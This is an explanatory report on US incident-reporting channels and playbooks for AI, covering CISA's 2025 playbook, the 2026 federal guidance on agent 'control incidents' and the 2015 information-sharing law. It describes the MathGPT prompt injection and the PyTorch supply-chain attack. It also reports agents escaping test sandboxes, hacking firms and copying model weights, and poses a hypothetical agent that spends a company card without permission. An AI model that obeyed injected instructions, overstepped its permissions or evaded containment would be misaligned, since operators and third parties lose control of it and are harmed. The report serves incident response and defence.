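# Government and industry channels and playbooks for responding to AI incidents

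## What an AI incident is and who has to be told

An AI incident is an attack on an AI system, a failure of the system, or behavior its operators did not intend, that results in harm or nearly does. Governments and AI companies have set up ways to tell each other about these incidents and respond to them. In the European Union and some American states, the law requires companies to report certain incidents. Much of the federal reporting system in the United States is voluntary, and companies report because they have agreed to or because they want help.

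A standing channel is a contact route between companies and government that exists before anything goes wrong. Each side knows whom to contact at the other, and both have agreed how to handle the information they exchange. A playbook is a written procedure that sets out who does what, and in what order, once an incident begins.

Officials want both in place early, mainly for reasons of time and trust. A company that finds intruders in its servers needs to know whom to call. It will also hesitate to share details of an unrepaired flaw until its lawyers know who will read them and whether a regulator could later use them against the company. Lawyers can settle those questions much more easily before an attack than during one. Practice also matters. Before it wrote its AI playbook, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants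 talk through an invented incident. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aim was to learn what an AI incident would require beyond the response to a conventional cyber incident, including what government and industry should share and how they should deal with each other. The National Security Agency also expects organisations that follow the guidance it released on 20 October 2026 to be better placed to recognise, contain and report an incident that occurs while they are testing a model (NSA, 2026).

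### "AI" and "super intelligence"

American documents on this subject began using a new term for AI in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Goudsward (2026) reported in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the Justice Department told its staff on 6 October to use it in most circumstances. Two weeks later, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that a State Department cable had extended the term to emails, speeches and official titles, but not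 to legal language or historical records.

The order's term "super intelligence" covers the same systems that an existing federal statute calls artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), which quotes the order. These are machine-based systems that work towards objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. A spam filter would probably qualify. In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. CISA's 2025 playbook cites the same statute, so the new name didn't change which systems are officially in scope.

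That could change. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves statutes, regulations and contracts as they stand, but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation, including a federal definition of "super intelligence". For now, both terms are in use. Giella found both on the State Department's web pages, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A developer that reports the same event to California and the federal government may therefore encounter both terms.

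### Two official definitions

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, gives a working definition of an "AI cybersecurity incident". The definition applies the usual concerns of computer security to AI: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the system runs when people need it). For example, if criminals break into a bank and alter the records from which its fraud-detection model learns, so that the model later approves their transfers, the bank has had an AI cybersecurity incident because they have damaged the integrity of an AI system without lawful authority.

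Twenty-one months later CISA, with NIST and NSA, defined a different kind of incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and take actions towards a goal, often for long stretches with little human supervision. When agents exceed their limits, the agencies call it an "SI control incident"; "AI control incident" means the same thing. Suppose a company sets an agent to tidy up a database, and the agent runs short of storage and spends $40,000 on more, using a company card number it found in a file. The agent took a significant action that nobody had asked for and broke a limit that its operator had every reason to take for granted, even though nobody had attacked anything.

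| | AI cybersecurity incident | AI control incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined it | CISA, January 2025 | NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 |
| What happens | An event actually or imminently endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of these | One or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, stated or implied, for defining the task or ensuring human oversight |
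| Place of the AI system | Target | Source |
| Danger that has not yet led to harm | Counts as an incident if it is imminent | Counts as a near-miss if no control incident has occurred |

NIST, NSA and CISA draw the contrast between source and target in a footnote that compares a control incident with the ordinary federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. CISA's 2025 definition narrows that ordinary definition to AI, so the same contrast applies. The footnote also makes clear that a control incident may not involve hacking. An agent might move machinery in an unauthorised way, contact outsiders without permission, or make payments, as in the example of the company card.

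One event can satisfy both definitions. For example, an agent that a developer is testing inside a sealed network might get out, break into the servers of another firm that hosts AI models, and copy one of the models. The developer would have a control incident because its agent was the source, and the hosting firm would have an AI cybersecurity incident because its AI system was the target. If the agent had instead broken into a payroll server with no AI on it, the firm would have had an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and CISA's 2025 definition would not strictly have applied.

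The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page for an agent to read and obey. If the agent then sends the attacker its operator's files, the agencies treat its actions as instructed by the attacker, and so do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same reasoning to a model in which somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor. From the outside, these cases may look exactly like an agent acting on its own, and an engineer may need time to study the records to tell them apart.

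"Significant" is looser. The agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work, so for now the judgement is largely left to the company. The agencies' descriptions of control incidents also differ. In its press release, NSA describes them as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, and gives as examples agents that connect to systems they should not touch, move sensitive data, or exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. The definition in the guidance is wider because it includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. That difference affects who finds out about an incident. A bank robbed through its fraud model will eventually notice the missing money, but when an agent oversteps inside its developer's own network, the developer may be the only one harmed and the only one in a position to notice.

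A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It would have been a near-miss if the agent in the sealed network had opened a file containing the password for outside network access, but the test had ended before the agent used it. The developer would still have learned that somebody left a password where agents could read it. The agencies say near-misses deserve attention because they can expose weak points in the controls.

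Plain misuse fits neither definition well. If a criminal asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital and it complies, the AI system is a tool rather than the target or an uninstructed source. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a workshop held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants, covers a broader range of incidents. These include attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. For someone deciding whether to report an incident, this broader description is probably closer to what officials would want to hear about. The two narrower definitions are more useful for working out what has happened and whose engineers can stop it.

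### From detection to recovery

Take the agent that escaped from the sealed network. If governments become involved, the incident goes through seven stages:

1. Detection. A monitoring program at the developer flags traffic leaving the test network, or the hosting firm sees a login it cannot explain.
2. Recognition. A person concludes that the odd signal is an incident and works out roughly what sort. This can be slow with agents, which may be using passwords and tools that their operator gave them, so that much of what they do looks like ordinary work.
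3. Notification. The developer tells the hosting firm and the government, or the hosting firm gets there first.
4. Assignment of a lead. Officials settle which government body coordinates the response, or which body handles each part of it.
5. Decision. Somebody with the authority to do so chooses a course, which might be a public warning, a request that the developer shut its agents down, or simply waiting for better information.
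6. Action. Engineers, investigators and agencies carry the decision out.
7. Recovery. The hosting firm repairs its systems, and the developer checks that the containment holds before it lets the agents run again.

Real events are less orderly. A developer would presumably stop its agents as soon as it understood what they were doing, well before any official had decided anything, and people often have to recognize an incident again when new evidence turns up. The order still matters because a government cannot make decisions about an incident it has not heard of, and a delay at an early stage holds up every stage that depends on it.

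NIST, NSA and CISA use different stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. These stages cover the company's work, starting before the incident. Choosing a lead agency and the government's own decision are not among them. Reporting comes last in their table, but a company hoping for government help during an incident would have to make contact much sooner.

Who should make that contact is partly unsettled. One company may develop a model, another (the deployer) may build it into a product, and a third may be using the product when the incident occurs. Each sees a different part of the event. After the May workshop, NIST listed clarifying coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as one area for future work.

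### The bodies that receive the reports

The two companies in the escaped-agent case might well contact different parts of government. The hosting firm, as the victim of a break-in, would most naturally turn to CISA or the FBI. The developer might first contact the government testers who already know its model.

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. Companies and agencies share information about threats and plan together through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). The FBI investigates incidents, which means it gathers evidence and tries to establish who was responsible. It holds this role under PPD-41, the 2016 presidential directive on significant cyber incidents.

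The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity, especially for the government's most sensitive systems and the companies that supply the military. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write the October guidance.

The government's main centre for testing commercial AI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). NIST (2025) added that the centre would stay within the agency. By October 2026 it was signing documents as the Center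 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" is still the most convenient name for the centre under all three titles.

Lutnick designated CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing, joint research and developing best practice on commercial AI. CAISI also tests models before and after release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

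Britain divides the work in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the government and has no regulatory powers. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations respond to serious cyberattacks. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

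## How a report moves through CISA's AI playbook

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) sets out what a company should send CISA when somebody attacks an AI system, and what CISA will do with the information. CISA wrote it mainly for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), but other companies that develop, supply or use AI can follow the same steps. A company decides who may read its report, fills in a checklist and sends it. CISA then checks the report, combines it with information from other sources, and decides whether to warn others or take further action.

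### The exercises behind the playbook

CISA held its two tabletop exercises in Reston, Virginia, in June 2024 and in San Francisco that September. About 150 people from industry, the federal government and abroad took part. CISA wanted to see how companies would handle a multi-stage AI incident and to find gaps in company and government response plans. It had a draft of the playbook by the San Francisco exercise, where AI companies tested it alongside operators of critical infrastructure (power, water, banking and similar services) that were adopting AI.

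CISA's account of the exercises doesn't list the passages it changed afterwards, so it's hard to judge how much the exercises affected the playbook. CISA did change the planned title, "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", to one that uses the word "cybersecurity", which suits a document that covers attacks on AI but leaves out most other ways AI can do harm. Discussing an invented incident also can't show how long CISA would take to handle a real report.

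### Sending the report

A JCDC member normally emails a completed checklist to JCDC. It can also use CISA's online incident form, which encrypts the report in transit, and should then email its JCDC contact to say so. Companies outside JCDC can write to its shared mailbox. CISA has a separate page for reporting flaws that are not yet public, because attackers could also use a working demonstration of an unrepaired flaw.

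The online form covers every kind of cyber incident, and CISA revised it in November 2026. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agency removed duplicate questions and made others more specific. The form now uses terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the research organisation MITRE maintains. If two companies describe the same technique in the same words, an analyst can more easily see that one group may have attacked both.

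CISA estimates that a company needs 30 minutes to gather the facts and complete the form. That seems optimistic for an AI incident that engineers don't yet understand. A company can file a report without signing in, but signing in lets it save a draft, track the report and follow up with CISA. The form's options for describing what happened are malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats. None of these obviously fits an agent that exceeded its limits without being attacked.

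### Deciding who may read it

A company may be willing to tell CISA about a break-in and unwilling to tell its competitors. The playbook has a handling checklist for this, and the sender marks the report with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). Security teams around the world use these labels to limit how far information travels:

- TLP:RED. Only the individual recipients may see the information.
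- TLP:AMBER. Recipients may pass it to people who need it in their own organisation and among its clients. A stricter version, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN. Recipients may share it within their community, for example with other security teams, but may not publish it.
- TLP:CLEAR. Recipients may share it with anyone.

The label affects how useful the report is to other companies. If a company sends the address of an attacker's server under RED, the CISA analyst who receives it can learn from it but must ask the company's permission before warning others. Under GREEN, the analyst could warn other security teams right away. A company might reasonably start with AMBER and relax the label once it has fixed the flaw.

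CISA commits to respecting the labels when it shares information with industry, other federal bodies, state and local governments, and foreign partners. But the protocol is a professional convention with no legal force of its own, so a company has to rely on the 2015 sharing law for legal protection.

### Filling in the checklist

The playbook includes a completed checklist for a real attack on MathGPT, a public web app that answered math questions. The app used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was poor at exact arithmetic but could write short programs to do it. When a user typed a question, GPT-3 turned it into Python code, and the app ran the code and displayed the answer.

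In January 2023 a researcher typed instructions instead of a question, telling GPT-3 to ignore what the app's developers had told it. GPT-3 wrote the code the researcher wanted, and the app ran it. The researcher used this to get the app's secret key for GPT-3 and to make the app stop responding. The researcher then told the developers, who blocked some prompts and replaced the key.

CISA sorts the information it wants under nine headings. The facts of the MathGPT attack fit them roughly like this:

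| Heading | What CISA wants to know | MathGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempt, suspicious activity or a flaw; how the reporter learned of it, and how sure the reporter is | A confirmed attack, known at first hand |
| First detection | How the attacker got in, how anyone noticed, and when | Through the app's ordinary question box; the researcher told the developers |
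| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, or that worry the reporter | The app ran code that the model wrote in response to a stranger's text |
| Affected AI systems | The model's name, version, task and developer, and any agents or outside platforms in use | GPT-3, used to turn questions into Python code |
| Affected users or victims | Who they are, how many, what they lost, and which outside systems the model could reach | The app's operators, and users while it was down |
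| Broader impacts | Spread to other systems, disruption to business, effects on suppliers | An attacker with the key could have used up the app's budget for GPT-3 |
| Mitigations | What the company has done, and whether it worked | Filters on some prompts, and a new key |
| Attribution | Who did it, by what technique, and how sure the reporter is | A researcher who came forward; prompt injection |
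| Technical data | The attacker's prompts and the model's responses, and whether anyone has seen the method before | The instructions to the model, and the code it produced |

The most useful evidence here is a few lines of English and the model's reply, so CISA asks for both. In a conventional incident, it might be a malicious file or the address of a server. CISA also asks which outside systems the model could reach, which matters more for AI than for most software. MathGPT could do little beyond running code on its own host, but a company's agent might have access to the company's email, payments and customer files.

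This example is unusually easy to report because the attacker explained everything. The developers could have filled in almost every line of the form within a day. A company that has just found strange traffic on its network would leave most of it blank, so CISA accepts incomplete reports. It also accepts reports of unconfirmed suspicions and failed attempts.

Several headings are meant for deliberate attacks, where CISA asks for the malicious actor's identity, tools and attempts to hide the traces. If an agent broke its operator's rules without an attacker involved, the company would have little to enter under those headings, and a fuller account of the agent's task and permissions would probably be more useful.

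### From report to warning

Once a report arrives, CISA combines it with others and checks whether it is accurate. For the MathGPT report, CISA might try the same prompts on a copy of the app and search for complaints from other firms whose software runs code written by a model. If it found five similar reports of stolen keys in a week, they might be part of a campaign rather than a problem for one developer.

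Analysts then work out how the attack succeeded and add what they know from other sources, a step CISA calls enrichment. They also remove details that identify the victim. For MathGPT, they could leave out the app's name and describe the general mistake of running code from a model that any stranger could instruct. They could then match the attack to an entry in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, so defenders who had never heard of MathGPT would recognise the problem.

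Defensive action comes next. In a case like this one, it would probably be a notice advising developers to run such code in isolation and keep secret keys out of its reach. CISA may ask the company for more detail at any point, or arrange for its analysts to talk directly to the company's engineers. The steps can therefore overlap, and a good tip may lead to a warning before the analysis is complete.

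### Enhanced coordination and the PyTorch attack

CISA uses what it calls "enhanced coordination" for incidents that need several organisations to act at once. The playbook's example of an attack on PyTorch shows why this might be necessary.

PyTorch is a free software library for building AI models. Its maintainers publish a trial version every night, which depends on smaller packages that the installer looks up by name. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package to the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software, under the same name as one of those packages, and the installer chose it over the genuine one. People who installed the trial version on Linux in the usual way between 25 and 30 December also received the malicious package, which could send sensitive information from their machines to the attacker. PyTorch's maintainers announced the problem on 30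 December and stopped using the compromised name.

No single organisation could have dealt with all of this. The maintainers controlled PyTorch, the operators of the package index controlled the public store, and the information had been stolen from machines belonging to companies and universities that may not have known they were victims. Under the playbook, CISA could help identify those victims and tell them to change their passwords. It could send security teams the digital fingerprint of the malicious file so they could search for it, and work with other organisations to shut down the server that received the stolen data. It could also publicly explain the technique, because it might work on other AI libraries.

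CISA's list of possible actions also includes helping organisations directly and reassessing the threat as it changes. It may take one or several of these actions. The playbook has no numerical trigger for moving from routine sharing to enhanced coordination, so that decision depends on the agency's judgement. PyTorch's maintainers dealt with the attack two years before the playbook existed, so the case illustrates the idea but is not evidence of how well CISA would carry it out.

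### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The legal basis for much of this is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It allows companies to share information about cyber threats with the government and among themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains, and removes several reasons for keeping quiet. If a company meets the law's conditions:

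- it does not give up the confidentiality of its communications with its lawyers by sharing the information;
- proprietary information keeps its protection;
- journalists, competitors and others cannot obtain the information through freedom of information requests;
- regulators may not use it in enforcement against the company;
- the company has protection from lawsuits over what it shared through the Department of Homeland Security's official process.

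Protection from lawsuits depends on using the official process, so a company's lawyers may care a good deal about which route its engineers use. An informal phone call to a friend in another agency might not have the same protection. The law also has an antitrust provision, without which competitors would have some reason to worry about exchanging information. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* lists this provision among the protections that disappear when the law expires.

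The law covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Roughly, an indicator is information that helps identify or describe a threat, and a defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces one. CISA acknowledges that AI information is covered only if it meets one of these definitions. In the MathGPT report, the attacker's prompts would probably count as an indicator and the new filter as a defensive measure. A general account of how a company trained its model might be neither. This limit could matter most when an agent misbehaves without an attacker, because the information that explains the event may be about training and testing.

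The law is in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress let it lapse until 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes that renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date from the end of September to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

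A retroactive renewal should help companies that shared information during a gap, but when they were deciding whether to share, they couldn't be sure Congress would pass one. Companies kept sharing in the autumn of 2025 but had to reconsider the legal risks, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). A lapse therefore seems more likely to make reports slower and less detailed than to stop them.

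Few people in the debate object to the law itself. On 1 November, 35 business groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to extend it for ten more years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster, and that legal certainty helps them do it. The administration's senior cyber officials also want a simple extension.

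The obstacle in the Senate is Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and wants any long renewal to include limits on CISA itself. He accuses the agency of having threatened free speech through its past work on disinformation, which the Biden administration, then in charge of the agency, denied. The House has put a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's version has none. Congress often passes that bill around the turn of the year, which could easily be after 11 December.

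### What the playbook does not cover

The playbook is voluntary for both CISA and companies, and it doesn't override any existing legal duty to report. It also sets no deadline for CISA to acknowledge a report, analyse it or warn others, so a company that sends a complete checklist can't know when it will hear back.

CISA also excludes "AI safety topics" from the playbook, which it describes as risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and questions of fairness and ethics. It tells companies to deal with dangers to people or property promptly under their own procedures. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses. If criminals alter the system so that it recommends too much, the hospital can report the tampering through the playbook but must handle the danger to patients separately. If the system recommends too much because its developers made a mistake, the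 playbook does not apply.

The exclusion is understandable for a cybersecurity agency, since its staff know more about networks than about medicine or chemical plants. But it creates a problem early in an incident, when a company may not know whether it is facing an attacker or a malfunction. A cautious engineer would report the event anyway, and CISA's willingness to accept uncertain reports somewhat supports doing so.

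### The argument over trust

CISA argues that companies should voluntarily share information "early and often", mainly because AI systems are complicated and the cause of a failure can be hard to find. Each company sees its own part of an attack, and CISA can compare the parts. CISA (2025) adds in its release notice that the procedures can help protect organisations "if adopted".

Voluntary reporting also lets companies share suspicions and failed attacks, which may be the earliest signs of a campaign. When a law requires reporting, a company will usually ask its lawyers whether the event meets the legal definition. The disadvantage of a voluntary system is that CISA hears only from companies that choose to report, and companies that have made embarrassing mistakes have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

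Sam Kinch, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security and US Cyber Command, praises the playbook's checklist in CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, but argues that its success depends on trust. He writes that after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, many firms feared that federal agencies would use details of an incident against them or expose their data. He wants the government to apply the legal protections strictly, follow clear rules for handling the information it receives, and provide secure ways to send it.

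Kinch also complains that the department has often taken weeks or months to pass threat information from companies and local governments to partners such as the FBI and Cyber Command. He gives no figures, and he now works for Tanium, which sells security software. Still, the complaint is plausible, and the playbook contains no deadline that would prevent such delays. A warning that reaches other companies a month after the attack may do little for them, and the company that reported the attack has less reason to report another.

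### CISA's readiness in 2026

The playbook also depends on CISA having enough people to read the reports. The agency has lost a third of its staff, according to *The US agency that defends federal networks did not have its own* (Constantin, 2026). In June 2026, after a year of layoffs, buyouts and restructuring, it was preparing to hire hundreds of people (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*). By 10 September, it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). New staff will help, but they can't immediately replace the former staff whom security teams at AI companies knew and trusted.

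The agency also lacks a permanent director. Starks (2026) reports in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that Andersen has won praise as acting director, but that his legal time limit in the role was running out in early November and the White House had no other candidate in mind.

In May 2026, CISA learned that a contractor had copied some of its code, along with passwords and keys, to a public page on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The material had been there for almost six months, according to *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026). It included administrators' credentials for three servers in the part of Amazon's cloud that serves government customers. A researcher at the security firm GitGuardian found the material and emailed the contractor, then tried a CISA page meant for software flaws, and finally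 went to a reporter, who reached CISA on 15 May.

In its review of the incident, published in July, CISA admitted that its reporting channels were "not well defined" and that it had no playbook for an incident involving GitHub or cloud services, so it had to spend time writing one early in the response. Krebs reports that the agency did have a playbook for cyber incidents, contrary to some headlines that claimed it had no incident playbook at all, but that this playbook did not cover the situation.

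CISA quickly took the public page offline and found from its records that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own systems. But it took more than 48 hours to cancel the Amazon keys and many of the other important secrets, a delay the agency blamed on the complexity of its systems and their connections to its partners' systems. GitGuardian also complains that CISA ignored nine automated alerts. CISA's security staff may never have seen them, because the firm normally sends such alerts to the account that exposed the secret, and this account belonged to the contractor.

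The researcher had important information but couldn't find the right person to tell, and once the report arrived, the staff had no procedure that fitted it. Anyone planning for an AI incident would recognize both problems. CISA at least has a playbook for attacks on AI systems. To its credit, it also published its mistakes, which may persuade some companies to be equally open.

Since then the agency has been reorganising. In October it adopted a strategy with a year-long timetable for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November Andersen sent senior leaders a memo on priorities to consider in every decision (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta,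 2026) describes what appears to be the same plan, which lists what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond. If staff use the list, important reports should reach senior officials sooner, but it is too early to tell.

CISA promised to update the AI playbook periodically, but the January 2025 edition still appears to be current. Agents have become much more capable since then, and an updated checklist could cover what an agent was trying to do, what permissions it had and whether its operator has managed to stop it.

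AI developers may eventually have another place to share information. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which member companies exchange warnings about threats, and banks have used theirs for decades. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called on the Department of Homeland Security to create an ISAC for AI, with help from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The plan gave no opening date, and it is unclear how much progress the department has made.

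An AI-ISAC could be useful because a developer's competitors are often best able to understand its problem. If one company discovers a prompt that makes its agents hand over passwords, other companies will want to test their own agents that day, without waiting for CISA's analysis. But because the members would be rivals exchanging sensitive information, they would want the antitrust and liability protections of the 2015 sharing law. If that law lapses again on 11 December, their lawyers may well advise them to wait before sharing.

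## Guidance for incidents caused by AI agents

CISA's 2025 playbook is most useful when somebody has attacked an AI system, and much less useful when a company's own agent has broken out of a test without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for the second situation in October 2026. They followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test models.

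The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards are a particular concern. Developers have good reasons to test such models. For example, to find out whether a model could break into a bank, testers need a version that will attempt it, but that version could do a lot of damage if it got out. The agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. NSA (2026) goes further and encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them, although a dental practice with a booking chatbot would have little to implement.

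Much of the advice is ordinary computer security. The agencies link individual items to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security goals, so a security team can see which of its existing controls already meet the advice. They think agents need additional measures because agents can act on their own and are nondeterministic, meaning the same agent may act differently when given the same task twice. A hundred test runs without a problem therefore don't guarantee that the next one will go the same way.

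| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
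| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

### Limiting what an agent can do

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in one program overnight. Under the first practice, the company would give the agent access only to that program's code and the tools it needs. The agent would run on a machine that the company deletes afterwards. If the agent needed the internet, its traffic would go through a monitored gateway, and where possible the agent could reach only addresses on an approved list. If several agents shared the work, they could communicate only through channels the company had chosen.

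The company would also look for places where an agent could leave something behind. The agencies are especially concerned about ways to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to run a model unmonitored. Shutting down the original agent would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

The agencies tell companies to design their security assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in it. After the summer of 2026, this pessimistic assumption seems right. It means a company shouldn't rely on a single barrier, because somebody will eventually misconfigure it.

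Companies should also tell agents clearly what the task covers and where its limits are, because the definition of a control incident includes breaches of limits that the operator only implied. If the company whose agent bought $40,000 of storage had written one sentence about spending, the agent might have obeyed it, and nobody would later have to argue about whether the agent broke a rule.

Another item is a control policy, which sets out how the company will respond to particular scenarios. Software can enforce this policy automatically. For example, if an agent tries to reach an address that isn't on the list, the software could cut the agent's connection and then alert an engineer. Because the company has made this decision in advance, the software doesn't have to wait for the engineer, who may be asleep.

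Before relying on these controls, the company should red-team them, or deliberately attack them to find weaknesses. The agencies recommend using both people and AI systems, but AI systems only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems, since an agent trying to escape might succeed. They list AI red-teaming for critical systems as an area for future work.

### Severity scores, drills and incoming reports

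For the second practice, which covers people and procedures, the agencies ask each company to establish indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. An indicator might be an unexpected login. Staff would use the criteria to help decide whether it is an incident, and the score to rate how serious it is.

The agencies say severity can depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. These factors can conflict, which makes a severity score hard to design. Suppose one agent deletes a test database, while another copies its weights to an outside server, where they sit unused. The deletion has done more damage so far, but most engineers would worry more about the copied weights. A company that scored incidents only by the damage already done would wrongly rank the deletion as more severe.

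Until the agencies produce a common scale, each company has to build its own. One developer might rate an unauthorised email to a stranger two out of five, while another rates it four. Officials who received both reports could not easily tell which incident was worse, or whether incidents were becoming more serious across the industry.

The scores also affect how much of the guidance a company follows, because the agencies say some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. This gives a company that wants to avoid attention a reason to score its incidents low. A common scale would make artificially low scores easier to notice. Until then, companies could write down their scales before an incident and show them to an outside auditor.

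The agencies also want companies to run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A single company can run a smaller, more practical drill than CISA's tabletop exercises. It might start a harmless agent in a test network on a Saturday night, have the agent break a rule, and time how long staff take to notice and stop it. Staff may learn that only one engineer can revoke a certain password, and that this engineer can't be reached. Practicing the reporting stage also matters, because staff may otherwise discover during a real incident that nobody knows who is allowed to call the government.

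The agencies also ask companies to set up channels through which affected third parties can report control incidents and send information. If an agent breaks into another firm's server, that firm may notice before the developer does. Its security staff might see only a strange login from a cloud provider's address, and they would need someone at the developer who can check whether a test was running at the time.

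A developer could publish a dedicated address for warnings, have someone read it at all hours, and give that person access to the records of current tests. An ordinary customer support address would probably not be enough, since a warning can easily get lost there, as one did during CISA's GitHub leak. The person reading the reports would also need to check who sent them, since someone could easily use a false report to make a competitor halt its work.

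The agencies also ask companies to work with independent auditors and evaluators. According to Johnson, the auditors would assess companies' controls and monitoring during agent tests. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI already depend too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't hire established cybersecurity or incident response firms. The criticism has some force, because investigating a break-in is a specialised job. But an investigator who has spent a career on criminal gangs may not know how to read the records of several hundred agents. METR's staff do this sort of work regularly, and a large developer could afford to use both kinds of organisation.

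### Watching the agents and shutting them down

Companies test so many agents that people can't review everything the agents do. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the volume of data has led leading developers to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in test environments, Johnson reports. The agencies warn against relying on AI systems alone for this. Cybersecurity and AI experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

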